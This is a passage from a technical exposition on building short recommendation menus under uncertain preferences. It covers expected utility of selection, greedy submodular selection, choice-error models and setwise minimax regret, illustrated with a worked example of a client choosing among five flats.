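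The case for decision 5 is stronger than the case for showing x5 on a menu. A person facing Troffaes's coin must decide without knowing its bias, and decision 5 has the best worst-case expected gain of the six, so a cautious person who can't or won't randomise may well choose it. The client picking a flat knows the weight that the agent is unsure of, so she doesn't need to hedge. If she doesn't know her own weight, she is in the same position as the person with the coin, and x5 becomes a reasonable choice. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare both criteria with the rule of choosing the best worst case. All three give the same answer when the set of probabilities has only one member.

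Another drawback of pairwise comparison is that it can readmit an option it had ruled out. In the coin example, only decision 5 dominates decision 4. If an adviser deletes 5 because it is never best and then repeats the pairwise test on the remaining decisions, 4 passes. The test for potential optimality avoids this problem because removing an option that is never best doesn't change which option is best at each weight.

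Checking for E-admissibility also takes less computation than checking for maximality. With n options, Troffaes counts n linear programs for E-admissibility and n² − n for maximality, or 500 against 249,500 when there are 500 options, though each E-admissibility program is larger because it includes a constraint for every option. He suggests a quick first pass that compares each option's best case with the worst cases of the others. If the client's w1 is at least 0.5, x2 never scores below 0.55, while x1, x3 and x5 never score above 0.515, so the agent can drop those three without comparing them weight by weight.

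### When the preferences themselves have gaps

So far the client has had a definite weight that the agent did not know. The earlier client whose priorities only place w1 between 0.4 and 0.6 has no such weight, and ranks one flat above another only when it scores higher at every weight in that range. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* gives axioms under which a set of expected utilities represents preferences that rank only some pairs of options. The agent can therefore run the same tests as before.

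But what he finds has a different meaning when she hasn't ranked every pair. An option is *maximal* for her if she prefers no other option to it, and *optimal* if she considers it at least as good as every other. When someone can rank every pair on a finite list, the maximal options are also the optimal ones. Here she prefers x1 to x3 and x5, and x2 to x4, but has no ranking between x1 and x2, so both are maximal and no flat is optimal.

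The agent would offer this menu of x1 and x2 even if he knew everything about her preferences, because she ranks these two flats above the rest and neither above the other. If he named x2 alone, he would be adding a judgement that she has not made. It would help to tell her that the menu reflects her preferences and not only his ignorance of them. If he said "I don't know which of these you'd prefer", she might think harder about her priorities, when she could take either flat because nothing in those priorities decides between them.

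The case for removing x5 is also weaker when a client has gaps in her preferences than when she has a definite weight. Her priorities may be so indefinite that they allow every value of w1 from 0 to 1. She then has no definite weight that would lead her to x1 or x2, and she prefers neither of them to x5. By the standard of maximality, x5 is acceptable and belongs on the menu. Yet she prefers a coin toss between x1 and x2 to x5, because the toss has a higher expected utility at every weight. Once the coin has landed, she has a flat that she does not prefer to x5. Someone who judges plans as a whole will say that she should toss the coin and that x5 can be removed, while someone who judges each flat against the others will not object if she takes x5.

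### Coverage sets and the shape of utility

In planning problems with several objectives, the options are policies, such as rules for releasing water from a reservoir. They are not listed in advance, so a program has to compute them. A *coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every utility function the user might have. The right set therefore depends on which utility functions are possible.

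If utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, the agent needs to keep only the potentially optimal policies. These form a *convex coverage set*, which for the flats is x1 to x4. If the agent knows only that the client wants more of each feature, it must keep x5 as well, because she might have a limit that no weighted sum can express. For instance, she might refuse any flat whose closeness is below 0.5 and want as much space as possible among the rest. Only x2, x4 and x5 meet that limit, and x5 has the most space of the three.

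Computing the full Pareto set every time, even as a precaution, can be a mistake. Two of the three reasons Osika and colleagues give are that the set may be excessive when the planner knows more about the user, for example that her utility is linear, and that it can be wrong if the planner overlooks randomised policies. If x1 and x2 were policies that a program runs many times, it could use x1 on about 73% of runs and x2 on the rest, for an average closeness of 0.5 and an average space of 0.549. This matches x5 on closeness and gives far more space, so a user who cared about averages would have no reason to want x5. The renter can't combine options this way because she will live in only one flat, and randomising would give her a 73% chance of getting one she has ruled out.

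The Pareto set can also be incomplete when outcomes are random and the user cares about the outcome she actually gets, not the average. Suppose policy A always scores 0.5 on both objectives, while policy B scores 1 on one objective and 0.1 on the other, with each objective equally likely to get the 1. B averages 0.55 on both, so a Pareto set computed from averages leaves out A. But a user whose utility is the product of the two scores gets 0.25 from A and 0.1 from B. Osika and colleagues mention a survey by Hayes and colleagues that argues for deriving the set from what is known about the problem and the user's utility.

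### Why the filtered list can still be too long

Filtering works well on the five flats because there are so few of them. In a larger problem, almost every option may pass the filters. Suppose there are 100 flats whose features lie at equal intervals along a quarter circle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Each is the sole best flat for some weight, so neither filter removes any of them, and the smallest menu that includes every client's best flat contains all 100. But each flat's largest lead over the others is only about 0.0001, so no client would notice if the agent dropped one.

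The number of solutions grows with the number of objectives, and Osika and colleagues note that even three or four objectives can overwhelm a decision-maker. The usual chart for many objectives draws each solution as a line across several parallel axes, which becomes cluttered when there are many solutions. Highlighting the best solution for each objective makes the chart easier to read, but these extremes may not be what anyone wants. Some researchers group similar solutions into clusters, though solutions with similar results may require quite different actions.

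To get from 100 options to five, the agent has to accept that some clients will lose something. An option's largest lead d is the most a client could lose if the agent dropped only that option. He cannot simply drop the options with the smallest leads, because an option's worth can depend on which others are on the menu. Among the flats, a client loses at most 0.089 if the agent drops only x1, and at most 0.07 if he drops only x3, because each can stand in for the other. If he drops both, no roomy flat is left, since the filter has already removed x5, and a client who cares only about space loses 0.55.

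## How is a short menu built from probabilities over preferences?

If an agent can say how likely each weight is, he can decide which losses to accept when he shortens a long list. Dropping a flat matters little if only an unlikely client would have wanted it, or if another flat on the menu suits her nearly as well. The expected utility of selection (EUS) takes both into account, so he can look for the menu of at most k flats with the highest EUS.

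### Menus for people who make mistakes

In *Optimal Recommendation Sets*, Price and Messinger (2005) proposed that recommender systems choose menus this way. Their criterion, "maximization of expected max", is the EUS of a chooser who never makes a mistake.

Viappiani and Boutilier consider such perfect choices unrealistic and define EUS more generally. Let P(x | S, w) be the probability that a client with weights w picks option x from menu S. Then

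EUS(S) = ∫ [sum over x in S of P(x | S, w) · u(x; w)] P(w) dw.

If she always picks the best option, that option has probability 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Otherwise the sum in brackets is a weighted average of the utilities on the menu. This average can't exceed the largest utility, so mistakes never raise a menu's value.

The agent can work out the integral by hand when only one weight is unknown. With ten unknown weights, he would draw perhaps a thousand sets of weights from his belief, compute what the client would get from the menu under each set, and average the results.

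### Why not list the k best options?

The obvious shortcut, a *top-k list* of the k options with the highest expected utility, can make a very poor menu. Viappiani and Boutilier show this with an example from Price and Messinger, in which a buyer compares four laptops. The buyer is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a travelling executive, who cares only about battery life.

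| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.550 |
| D | 1 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

The top-2 list is B and C. Either buyer would get 0.6 from it, which makes it the worst of the six possible pairs. The best pair is A and D, the two laptops with the lowest expected utility. It gives either buyer what he wants, so its EUS is 1. B and C rank highest because each is tolerable to both buyers, but C adds very little once B is on the menu.

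A and D remain the best pair even if some buyers would like a compromise. Suppose a third type, as common as each of the others, puts a weight of 0.52 on battery life and 0.48 on speed. These buyers like C best, and C now has the highest expected utility of the four. But they get 0.544 from D, only 0.008 less than from C, so A and D are worth 0.848 and no other pair exceeds 0.72. (Viappiani and Boutilier print 0.841 for this pair, but 1, 1 and 0.544 average 0.848.)

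The laptops are an extreme case. If every value of w1 is equally likely, the top-2 list of flats is x2 and x1, worth 0.662 against 0.674 for the best pair. The top-3 list is worth 0.679, against 0.680 for the best menu of three. The list does well here because the two top-ranked flats happen to suit different clients, but the ranking doesn't ensure this. If another flat in the same building as x2 came on the market, with features 0.89 and 0.2, its expected utility would be 0.545. The top-2 list would then be x2 and its near-copy, which together are worth no more than x2 alone.

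Top-k lists can also fail when everyone has the same tastes and only the quality of the options is uncertain. *Hitting the High Notes* (Mehta, Nadav and colleagues, 2020) studies how to choose k of n random variables to maximize the expected highest value, with applications including search results. Suppose two restaurants are certain to be worth 0.6, and a third is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, which the diner can tell by looking through the window before she chooses. A top-2 list contains the two safe restaurants, because the third has an expected value of only 0.5, and that menu is worth 0.6. A menu with one safe restaurant and the third is worth 0.8 on average, because she picks the third when it is worth 1 and the safe one otherwise.

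A top-k list is the best menu of its length in two situations. One is when the chooser picks at random. EUS is then the average of the options' expected utilities, so the k options with the highest expected utilities give the highest EUS. Viappiani and Boutilier conclude that systems that show top-k lists implicitly assume random selection. If that assumption were literally true, it would be better to show only the best option, because a client who picked at random from x2 and x1 would get an expected utility of 0.533, less than the 0.550 from x2 alone.

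In the other situation, she uses everything on the list. *Multi-Selection for Recommendation Systems* (2025) values a set of results by the t results the user likes best, where t = 1 describes somebody who wants one film for the evening. If she will watch all k films (t = k) and her total utility is the sum of what she gets from each, the list's value is the sum of the films' expected utilities. Choosing the k films with the highest expected utilities maximises it.

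### Different tastes or different features

Some recommender systems avoid near-copies by looking for options with different attributes. *Computing Optimal Subsets* (Binshtok, Brafman and colleagues, 2007) describes a method by desJardins and Wagstaff in which users say, for each attribute, whether its values within the selected set should be diverse or close to a particular value. This makes sense when the user will keep the whole set, such as photographs for an album. A user who will take only one option has less reason to care how varied the rest are.

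The two kinds of variety can favour different menus of flats. Of the ten possible pairs, x3 and x4 are the furthest apart in straight-line distance between their features, and x2 and x4 are the most similar. Suppose the client has said that closeness matters at least as much to her as space, and the agent thinks every w1 from 0.5 to 1 equally likely. She would never pick x3 over x4, so offering both is worth only as much as offering x4 alone, 0.750. The best pair is x2 and x4, at 0.758. Their features are similar, but clients with w1 below 2/3 prefer one flat and clients with w1 above 2/3 prefer the other.

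Options may also differ in ways that nobody cares about. A program that counts door colour as an attribute would treat two flats as diverse even if they differed only in the colour of their front doors. Using the belief about w avoids this, because an option raises a menu's EUS only if some possible client would prefer it to everything else on the menu.

### Adding one option at a time

Comparing every possible menu is impractical when there are many options. The example has only ten pairs of flats, but there are about 255 billion ways to choose five flats from 500. Price and Messinger proved that finding the best menu is *NP-complete* when the belief is a discrete distribution, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

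A special case shows why finding the best menu is difficult. Suppose each possible client gets a utility of 1 from any option she likes and 0 from the rest. The EUS of a menu is then the probability that it contains something the client likes. Asking whether k options are enough to please every possible client is the *set cover* problem, which is NP-complete. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that the difficulty comes from letting k grow. For a fixed k, the number of menus grows roughly as the kth power of the number of options, so a computer can check every pair of flats out of 500 but not every set of five.

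Price and Messinger suggested two approximations that need about as much computation as sorting the options into a top-k list. On synthetic and real-world data, the approximations did better than top-k lists and came very close to the best menu. Price and Messinger write that the improvement over top-k lists "is not a surprise" and that they were more surprised by how close the approximations came to the best menu.

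Viappiani and Boutilier use a *greedy algorithm*. It starts with the option that has the highest expected utility, then repeatedly adds whichever option raises the menu's EUS the most, until the menu has k options. To choose five flats from 500, it evaluates 2,490 menus. The table shows what each of the five flats in the example would add at each stage if every value of w1 is equally likely and the client makes no mistakes.

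| Already on the menu | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| x2 | 0.112 | – | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| x2, x1 | – | – | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0 |
| x2, x1, x4 | – | – | 0.006 | – | 0 |

Greedy takes x2, then x1, for an EUS of about 0.662. It misses the best pair, x1 and x4, at about 0.674. Once x2 is on the menu, x4 adds only 0.017, because most of the clients who would want x4 are nearly as happy with x2. Added to x1 alone, x4 would have gained 0.159. But greedy never removes an option it has chosen, so it can't correct its first step. (Viappiani and Boutilier also have a local search, *query iteration*, which can replace options already on the menu.)

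As the menu grows, the numbers in each column of the table never rise. This property is *submodularity*: if S is part of a larger menu Q, then for any option a,

EUS(S with a) − EUS(S) ≥ EUS(Q with a) − EUS(Q).

If the client makes no mistakes and menu Q contains every option in menu S, adding an option a to Q gains no more on average than adding it to S, whatever the belief about the client's weights. Under any particular weights, adding a gains the amount by which a beats the best option already on the menu, or nothing if it doesn't. The best option in Q is at least as good as the best in S, so a gains no more when added to Q. Averaging over the weights preserves this inequality. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, had already used this property to justify greedy selection.

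Submodularity limits how far greedy can fall short. Suppose it has built part of a menu, and the best menu of k options is worth D more. Adding all k of those options to the unfinished menu would gain at least D. Each of them gains at least as much when added on its own as it would after some of the others, so their separate gains add up to at least D, and at least one of them gains D/k or more. Greedy picks an option that is at least as good as that one, so every step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. If no utility is negative and an empty menu counts as worth zero, then after k steps greedy has reached at least

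1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k

of the best possible EUS. This is 75% for a menu of two and 70% for a menu of three, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63%, as k grows. The result is due to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, and applies to any submodular function whose value never falls when the set grows.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds for the renter, because three quarters of 0.674 is 0.505, and x2 alone would give her 0.550. Applying the same argument from the second step onwards gives a more useful bound. For a menu of two, greedy selection always achieves at least half of what the best pair gains over the best single option. With the flats, it achieves 90% of that gain. With the two types of laptop buyer, it picks B and then D (or C and then A), for an EUS of 0.8 and 56% of the possible gain, so its result can be close to the lower bound of one half.

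Submodularity also reduces computation, through a method called *lazy evaluation*. Because an option's gain can only shrink, its gain from an earlier stage is an upper limit on what it can add now. To choose a third flat, the greedy algorithm first re-evaluates x3, which had the highest gain at the previous stage but has fallen from 0.104 to 0.006. It then checks x4, which still adds 0.017. It can skip x5, whose earlier gain was only 0.010. With thousands of options, the algorithm can often skip nearly all of them after the first stage.

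A program can combine greedy selection with sampling. The server in *Multi-Selection for Recommendation Systems* receives a signal about a user's tastes, samples possible users from the probability distribution that signal implies, and greedily picks the results that serve the sample best. The server doesn't need a formula for the integral over all possible users, but users too rare to appear in the sample don't influence the menu.

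### Mistakes at a constant rate

Viappiani and Boutilier consider two models of how people choose wrongly. In the *constant-error model*, the client picks each option other than her favourite with the same small probability β, however bad it is. On a menu of k options, she picks the best one with probability 1 − (k − 1)β, which must be larger than β. A little algebra gives

EUS with errors = (1 − kβ) · (EUS without errors) + β · (sum of the options' expected utilities).

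A top-k list maximises the second term, so the more often people make mistakes, the more the options' individual expected utilities count. In the flats example, the best pair is x1 and x4 when β is below about 0.16. Above that, it is x1 and x2, the top-2 list.

When the client makes mistakes, adding an option can lower a menu's value because she may choose it over a better one. The table compares the best menus of each length when she makes no mistakes and when β is 0.1.

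| Flats on the menu | Best menu, no mistakes | EUS | Best menu, β = 0.1 | EUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x2 | 0.550 | x2 | 0.550 |
| 2 | x1, x4 | 0.674 | x1, x4 | 0.641 |
| 3 | x1, x3, x4 | 0.680 | x1, x2, x4 | 0.631 |
| 4 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 0.684 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 0.605 |
| 5 | all five | 0.684 | all five | 0.576 |

When β is 0.1, the agent should offer only two flats. Adding x5 to the best pair lowers the menu's value from 0.641 to 0.613, though it would do no harm if she never made mistakes. In the menus of three, x2 replaces x3 because x2 is a much better flat to choose by mistake.

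The decline depends on the model's assumption that the client is more likely to make a mistake when the menu is longer. Her total chance of a mistake is 10% with two flats and 40% with five. If it stayed at 10% for menus of any length, and she was equally likely to choose each of the other flats by mistake, adding x2 to the best pair would raise its value from 0.641 to 0.655.

Under the constant-error model, EUS remains submodular but can fall when the menu grows, so the 63% guarantee for greedy no longer applies. Viappiani and Boutilier turn to a randomised version by Buchbinder and colleagues, which picks at random among the most promising additions at each step. On average, it achieves at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the best value. For a menu of at most two flats with β at 0.1, this guarantees an average of only 0.236, which is less than the value of recommending any one of the five flats.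 Ordinary greedy, stopped as soon as no addition helps, selects x2 and x1, worth 0.636 compared with 0.641 for the best pair.

### Mistakes that depend on what is at stake

People seldom mistake a terrible flat for a good one, but they often confuse two that are nearly as good as each other. The *logistic model*, a standard one in research on choice, allows for this:

P(x | S, w) = e^(γ·u(x; w)) / [sum over y in S of e^(γ·u(y; w))].

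She makes fewer mistakes when γ is higher. She picks the worse of two options about 27% of the time when their utilities differ by 1/γ, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5/γ.

In this model, the odds of picking one option over another don't depend on what else is on the menu, a property known as *Luce's choice axiom*. The constant-error model violates the axiom, because with β at 0.1, the odds of picking the best flat over any other are 9 to 1 on a menu of two and 8 to 1 on a menu of three. Viappiani and Boutilier acknowledge that the axiom is among the more controversial in the theory of choice. One reason is that if the agent lists x4 twice, the odds that she ends up with x4 rather than x1 double, although she has no more reason to want it.

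When a client chooses between two options whose utilities differ by z, her average loss from mistakes is z / (1 + e^(γz)), the size of the loss times the chance of incurring it. Viappiani and Boutilier work through three cases with γ = 3. When the options differ by 0.01, the client is almost as likely to be wrong as right, but her average loss is only 0.005. When they differ by 1, she is seldom wrong, and her average loss is 0.047. A difference of 0.33 gives the largest average loss of the three, 0.089, because she still makes mistakes fairly often and each one loses her much more than in the first case.

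The cost therefore has a maximum. For two options it is about 0.278/γ. For a menu of k options, Viappiani and Boutilier prove that logistic errors never lower EUS by more than

Δ = (1/γ) · L((k − 1)/e),

where L(y), the *Lambert W function*, is the number x for which x·eˣ = y. The limit grows slowly, to about 0.46/γ for three options and 1.10/γ for ten. To convey how small it is, they point out that if two options differed by exactly the limit for a menu of two, the client would still pick the wrong one 43% of the time.

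That comparison is reassuring only when γ is fairly high. With γ = 10, the limit for two flats is 0.028 and the actual loss from offering x1 and x4 is 0.012, which leaves the pair worth 0.662. With γ = 1, the limit is 0.278, more than twice the 0.124 that the pair gains over x2 when the client makes no mistakes. The pair is then worth 0.544, less than x2 alone. The best pair is now x1 and x2, at 0.555, but that is barely more than x2 alone, so the pair is hardly worth showing. The best pair changes at a γ of about 2, where the client would overlook a difference of 0.5 about 27% of the time.

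Logistic errors destroy submodularity as well, so greedy selection on the true EUS has no guarantee. The agent can instead run greedy as if the client made no mistakes, and accept that the menu will be worth up to Δ less than he calculates. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the result reaches at least

1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k − Δ / (best EUS without errors)

of the best value possible with errors. For two flats this is 71% when γ is 10 and 34% when γ is 1. Greedy does much better than that in the example. Its pair, x2 and x1, is worth 0.647 when γ is 10, about 98% of the best, and when γ is 1 it is the best pair.

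For this client, knowing how reliably she chooses matters more than searching for a better menu. With γ at 10, the best pair beats the greedy pair by 0.015, but if γ is actually 1, an agent who shows her x1 and x4 gets her 0.118 less than he expected.

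## How is a short menu built when only limits on the preferences are known?

An agent who knows only a set W of possible weights, and not how likely each one is, cannot calculate the expected utility of selection. The agent can still calculate the most the client could lose, and choose a menu that keeps this loss small.

### A game against an adversary

*Minimax regret* treats the decision as a game. The agent names a flat, and an imaginary adversary then picks the weights in W under which the client would regret it most. The largest regret the adversary can cause is the flat's *max regret*:

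MR(x; W) = max over w in W of [max over y of u(y; w) − u(x; w)].

The agent recommends the flat with the smallest max regret. He imagines an adversary choosing the client's weights to make her loss as large as possible, but only to find a limit on that loss that holds whatever her weights turn out to be.

For a single flat, the agent has to check only the corners of W. The best available utility is a chain of straight lines, each steeper than the last, and the flat's own utility is one straight line, so the gap between them is always widest at one end of the range.

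| Flat | Regret if w1 = 0 | Regret if w1 = 1 | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| x2 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| x5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule picks x5, although no client would like it best. Every other flat suits some clients very well but would leave a client at one end of the range with a larger loss.

### Letting the client pick last

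With a menu, the game has a third move. The agent offers a set of flats, the adversary fixes the weights, and the client, who knows her weights, takes the flat she likes best. Viappiani and Boutilier call the largest loss she can then suffer the *setwise max regret* of the menu S:

SMR(S; W) = max over w in W of [max over y of u(y; w) − max over x in S of u(x; w)].

The client can lose at most 0.07 if she chooses between x1 and x4 after the adversary moves. If she had to commit before then, her best choice would be x1, and she would risk losing 0.65.

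To get that figure, the agent splits W according to which flat on the menu is better. The client takes x1 when w1 is below about 0.511 and x4 when it is above. In the lower part, the max regret of x1 is 0.07, at w1 = 0, where she would prefer x3. In the upper part, the max regret of x4 is 0.047, at w1 = 0.511, where she would prefer x2. The setwise max regret is the larger of the two, 0.07. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that this method works in general, so evaluating a menu of k options takes k ordinary max regret calculations.

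Checking the corners of W is no longer enough, because a menu's largest loss may occur at a weight where two of its options tie. With the menu of x3 and x4, the client loses nothing at either end of the range. But at w1 = 0.429, both flats are worth 0.429 and x1 is worth 0.539, so she loses 0.11.

### Why the best compromise makes a poor menu

An agent who has settled on x5 will get a better menu by choosing all the options together than by keeping x5 and adding a few alternatives. The table shows how much better.

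| Flats on the menu | Best menu | Setwise max regret | Best menu that includes x5 | Setwise max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x5 | 0.50 | x5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | x1, x4 | 0.07 | x4, x5 (or x2, x5) | 0.45 |
| 3 | x1, x3, x4 | 0.047 | x1, x4, x5 | 0.07 |
| 4 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | 0 | x1, x3, x4, x5 | 0.047 |

A client who cares only about space needs x1 or x3, and one who cares only about closeness needs x2 or x4. If a two-flat menu includes x5, at least one of these clients must take x5 and loses 0.45 or 0.50. Among longer menus, the best one that includes x5 is no better than the best menu with one flat fewer.

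The two flats in the best pair have individual max regrets of 0.65 and 0.75. Each is a very bad choice for some clients, but those clients will take the other one. If the menu instead lists the two flats with the smallest individual max regrets, x5 and x2, a client could still lose 0.45.

*Efficient Exact Computation of Setwise Minimax Regret for Interactive Preference Elicitation* (Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson, 2021) gives an example in which the best single recommendation is not part of the best pair. Three products score (4, 4), (2, 10) and (10, 2) on two criteria. The first is the best single recommendation, with a max regret of 6, compared with 8 for each of the others. Pairing it with either of the others leaves the max regret at 6, while offering the second and third together reduces it to zero.

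### Searching a list

When the options are on a list, the agent can compute the setwise max regret of every menu of k options and choose the menu with the lowest value. Viappiani and Boutilier's program took 277 seconds on average to do this for menus of two from a database of 506 houses. They did not find the method practical for menus of three.

Toffano and colleagues avoid evaluating most menus. Suppose the agent has found the menu of x1 and x2, with a setwise max regret of 0.1, and wants a better pair. At w1 = 1, only x4 scores less than 0.1 below the best flat, so a better pair must include x4. At w1 = 0, only x1 and x3 do, so the pair must also include one of those. At w1 = 0.43, it must include x1 or x2. Of the ten possible pairs, only the pair of x1 and x4 meets all three conditions.

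Toffano and colleagues' algorithm builds menus one option at a time and checks such conditions with a *SAT solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If a partial menu can't be completed in a way that meets the conditions, the algorithm skips every menu that begins with those options. They report a "very substantial speed up" over earlier exact methods.

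### Options that nobody has listed

A buyer configuring a computer chooses among thousands of combinations of compatible parts that no one has listed. For such cases, Viappiani and Boutilier use a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its variables describe all k options on the menu at once. For each set of weights, a yes-or-no variable marks the option the buyer would take, and a constraint requires a number M to be at least her regret from taking it. Solving the program gives the k options that make M as small as possible.

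There are infinitely many possible weights. Only the corners of W and the points where options tie can matter, but there may still be far too many of these to include. *Constraint generation* adds them as the need arises:

1. Solve the program for a small set of weights, which gives a menu and a value of M.
2. Find the weights in W at which that menu has the largest regret.
3. If this regret exceeds M, add those weights to the set and solve again. Otherwise the menu is optimal.

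Suppose the agent wants a menu of two flats and starts with the weights w1 = 0 and w1 = 1. The program returns x3 and x4, with M = 0. The true setwise max regret of this pair is 0.11, at w1 = 0.429, so he adds that weight. The program now returns x1 and x4, with M = 0.07. This is also the pair's true setwise max regret, so the search ends after considering three weights.

The agent can also stop early and know how far his menu might be from the best one. M is at most the smallest achievable regret, because the program has left out some weights, and the true regret of the menu it returns is at least that smallest regret. After the first round, he knows that the best pair has a regret between 0 and 0.11.

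The same loop works when the adversary controls more than the weights. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, consider a buyer who wants a "safe" car, which may mean air bags and child restraints to a parent but good brakes and roll bars to somebody who drives fast. Their adversary picks both the weights and the definition of "safe" from those that fit the buyer's answers so far. The program recommends the car with the smallest max regret. Each round adds one combination of weights and definition.

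As the menu grows, computing an exact solution soon takes too long for someone waiting at a screen. Viappiani and Boutilier tested configuration problems with 15 yes-or-no features and, on average, more than 5,000 possible products. Finding the best menu took under a second for two products, 39 seconds for three and over twelve minutes for five.

### The chain of adversaries

A quicker method builds the menu one option at a time, starting with the minimax-regret option. It finds the weights an adversary would choose, which are those at which the current menu does worst, and adds the option that is best under those weights. It repeats these two steps until the menu is long enough. Viappiani and Boutilier call this the *setwise chain of adversaries*. It took 0.2 seconds to choose five products in the configuration problems and 0.7 seconds to choose two of the 506 houses.

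In the flats example, the chain starts with x5. The adversary sets w1 to 1, so the agent adds x4. The worst-case w1 is then 0, so he adds x3, and after that x1. The setwise max regret falls from 0.50 with one flat to 0.45 with two, 0.11 with three and 0.047 with four. From two flats on, the regret is higher than that of the best menu of the same size, because the chain never removes x5.

The problem is the starting point. If the agent starts with x1 instead, the chain adds x4, x3 and x2 in turn, giving the best menu of each size from two to four. The method is fast enough for him to try several starting points and keep the best result.

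When preferences have probabilities, greedy selection has a guarantee because an option adds less as the menu grows. Setwise max regret lacks this property. Adding x3 to a menu of only x5 doesn't reduce the regret, since a client who cares only about closeness still loses 0.50. Once x4 is on the menu, adding x3 cuts the regret from 0.45 to 0.11. A method that judges options one at a time can therefore miss two that are useful only together.

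Viappiani and Boutilier's local search can improve a poor starting menu. It splits W according to which option on the menu is best, then replaces each option with the minimax-regret option for its own part of W. If the menu starts with x4 and x5, which tie at w1 = 0.375, the first round replaces x5 with x1 and x4 with x2. The second round puts x4 back in place of x2, and after that nothing changes. Viappiani and Boutilier write that one round is enough from any pair of flats, but this pair needs two. They prove that a round never increases the setwise max regret. The search can still stop too soon. For example, it leaves the menu of x1, x2 and x4 unchanged, with a regret of 0.07, when 0.047 is possible.

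In simulations with 187 student flats from a real rental database, the chain's menus were about as good before local search as after it. Both versions were better than a list of the k flats with the smallest individual maximum regrets.

### Guarding against low utility instead of regret

Viappiani and Kroer (2013), in *Robust Optimization of Recommendation Sets with the Maximin Utility Criterion*, replace regret with utility. Their *setwise maximin* rule looks for the menu that gives the client the most in the worst case, where the worst case is

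SMU(S; W) = min over w in W of [max over x in S of u(x; w)].

The best single flat under this rule is x1, which is never worth less than 0.35. The best pair is x1 and x2, which is never worth less than 0.526. The pair reaches this minimum at w1 = 0.466, where x1 and x2 tie. No other flat is worth more to a client with that weight, so a longer menu cannot raise the minimum.

This pair differs from the minimax-regret pair because the two rules differ on a client who cares only about closeness. She gets 0.9 from x2 and would get 1 from x4. Under the maximin rule, this gap doesn't matter, since 0.9 is well above 0.526. Under minimax regret, it is a loss of 0.1, which makes offering x4 better. The maximin choice therefore depends on the clients for whom nothing on the market is very good, and it can leave everybody else with avoidable losses.

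Viappiani and Kroer acknowledge that the maximin rule is pessimistic and often unsuitable, but argue that it fits high-stakes decisions that call for the strongest guarantees. It is also faster to compute than minimising max regret. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compares the two rules in a program that recommends one plan of action at a time, not a menu, using partial information about the user's goals. Maximin was again much faster, but simulated users had far less true regret with the plans that minimised max regret.

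### How many options are enough?

For the five flats, one option leaves a possible loss of 0.5, two leave 0.07, three leave 0.047 and four leave none, so adding a second flat removes most of the possible loss. Viappiani and Kroer found a similar pattern in randomly generated problems with five features. The guaranteed utility averaged 0.188 with one option, 0.349 with two and 0.366 with three, and did not rise after that, so the second option supplied about 90% of the gain.

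Problems with more features seem to need longer menus. With 15 features, the exact method ran out of time on some problems. The better of Viappiani and Kroer's two quick methods raised the guaranteed utility from 0.213 with one option to 0.290 with two and 0.375 with five, so the second option supplied only about half of the gain from five. That share may be low partly because the quick method missed better pairs.

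A simple argument gives a menu size that is always enough. Suppose there are m features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to one. Divide the scale of every feature except the last into t equal bands, and group the options that fall in the same bands. This makes at most t^(m−1) groups. Keep the option in each group that is best on the last feature.

For every discarded option, the menu contains another from the same group that is at least as good on the last feature and at most 1/t worse on each of the others. The client therefore loses at most 1/t, whatever her weights and however many options there were to begin with.

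The number of groups grows quickly with the number of features. To keep the loss below 0.1, the agent needs at most 10 options with two features, 100 with three and 10,000 with five. The argument also covers planning problems, in which each option is a policy. But the policies are not listed in advance, so a program might have to solve a separate planning problem for each group.

These numbers are upper limits, and a menu can often be much shorter when utility is a weighted sum. In the earlier example, 100 flats lie at equal intervals along a quarter circle, and each is the best flat for some client. If the menu contains every 33rd flat, starting with the first, it has four flats and no client can lose more than 0.028. Using every 11th flat instead gives a menu of ten and reduces the maximum loss to 0.0035.

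The menu can be so short because the loss grows with the square of the gap between neighbouring flats on it. Halving the gaps cuts the loss to about a quarter, and with two features this takes about twice as many flats. If the flats lay on a curved surface, the same improvement would take about four times as many flats with three features and 16 times as many with five. The number of flats needed grows more slowly than in the general argument, but still exponentially with the number of features.

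The general argument does not require a weighted sum. It holds for any utility function that falls by at most 1/t when a flat is up to 1/t worse on every feature. It fails for a client with a strict limit, who may reject a flat that just misses it.

When features range widely, a guarantee in percentages may be more useful. Suppose each feature runs from 1 to 100, and the agent divides each scale into 49 bands, making the top of each band 1.1 times its bottom. By the same reasoning, 49 options with two features, or 2,401 with three, are enough to ensure that no client loses more than about 9% of the utility she could have had. A menu built this way is an *approximate Pareto set*, because for every available option, it contains one that is nearly as good on every feature.

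Asking the client one easy question can also shorten the menu. If she says that closeness matters at least as much to her as space, x4 alone has a max regret of 0.05, which is lower than the best pair had before she answered.

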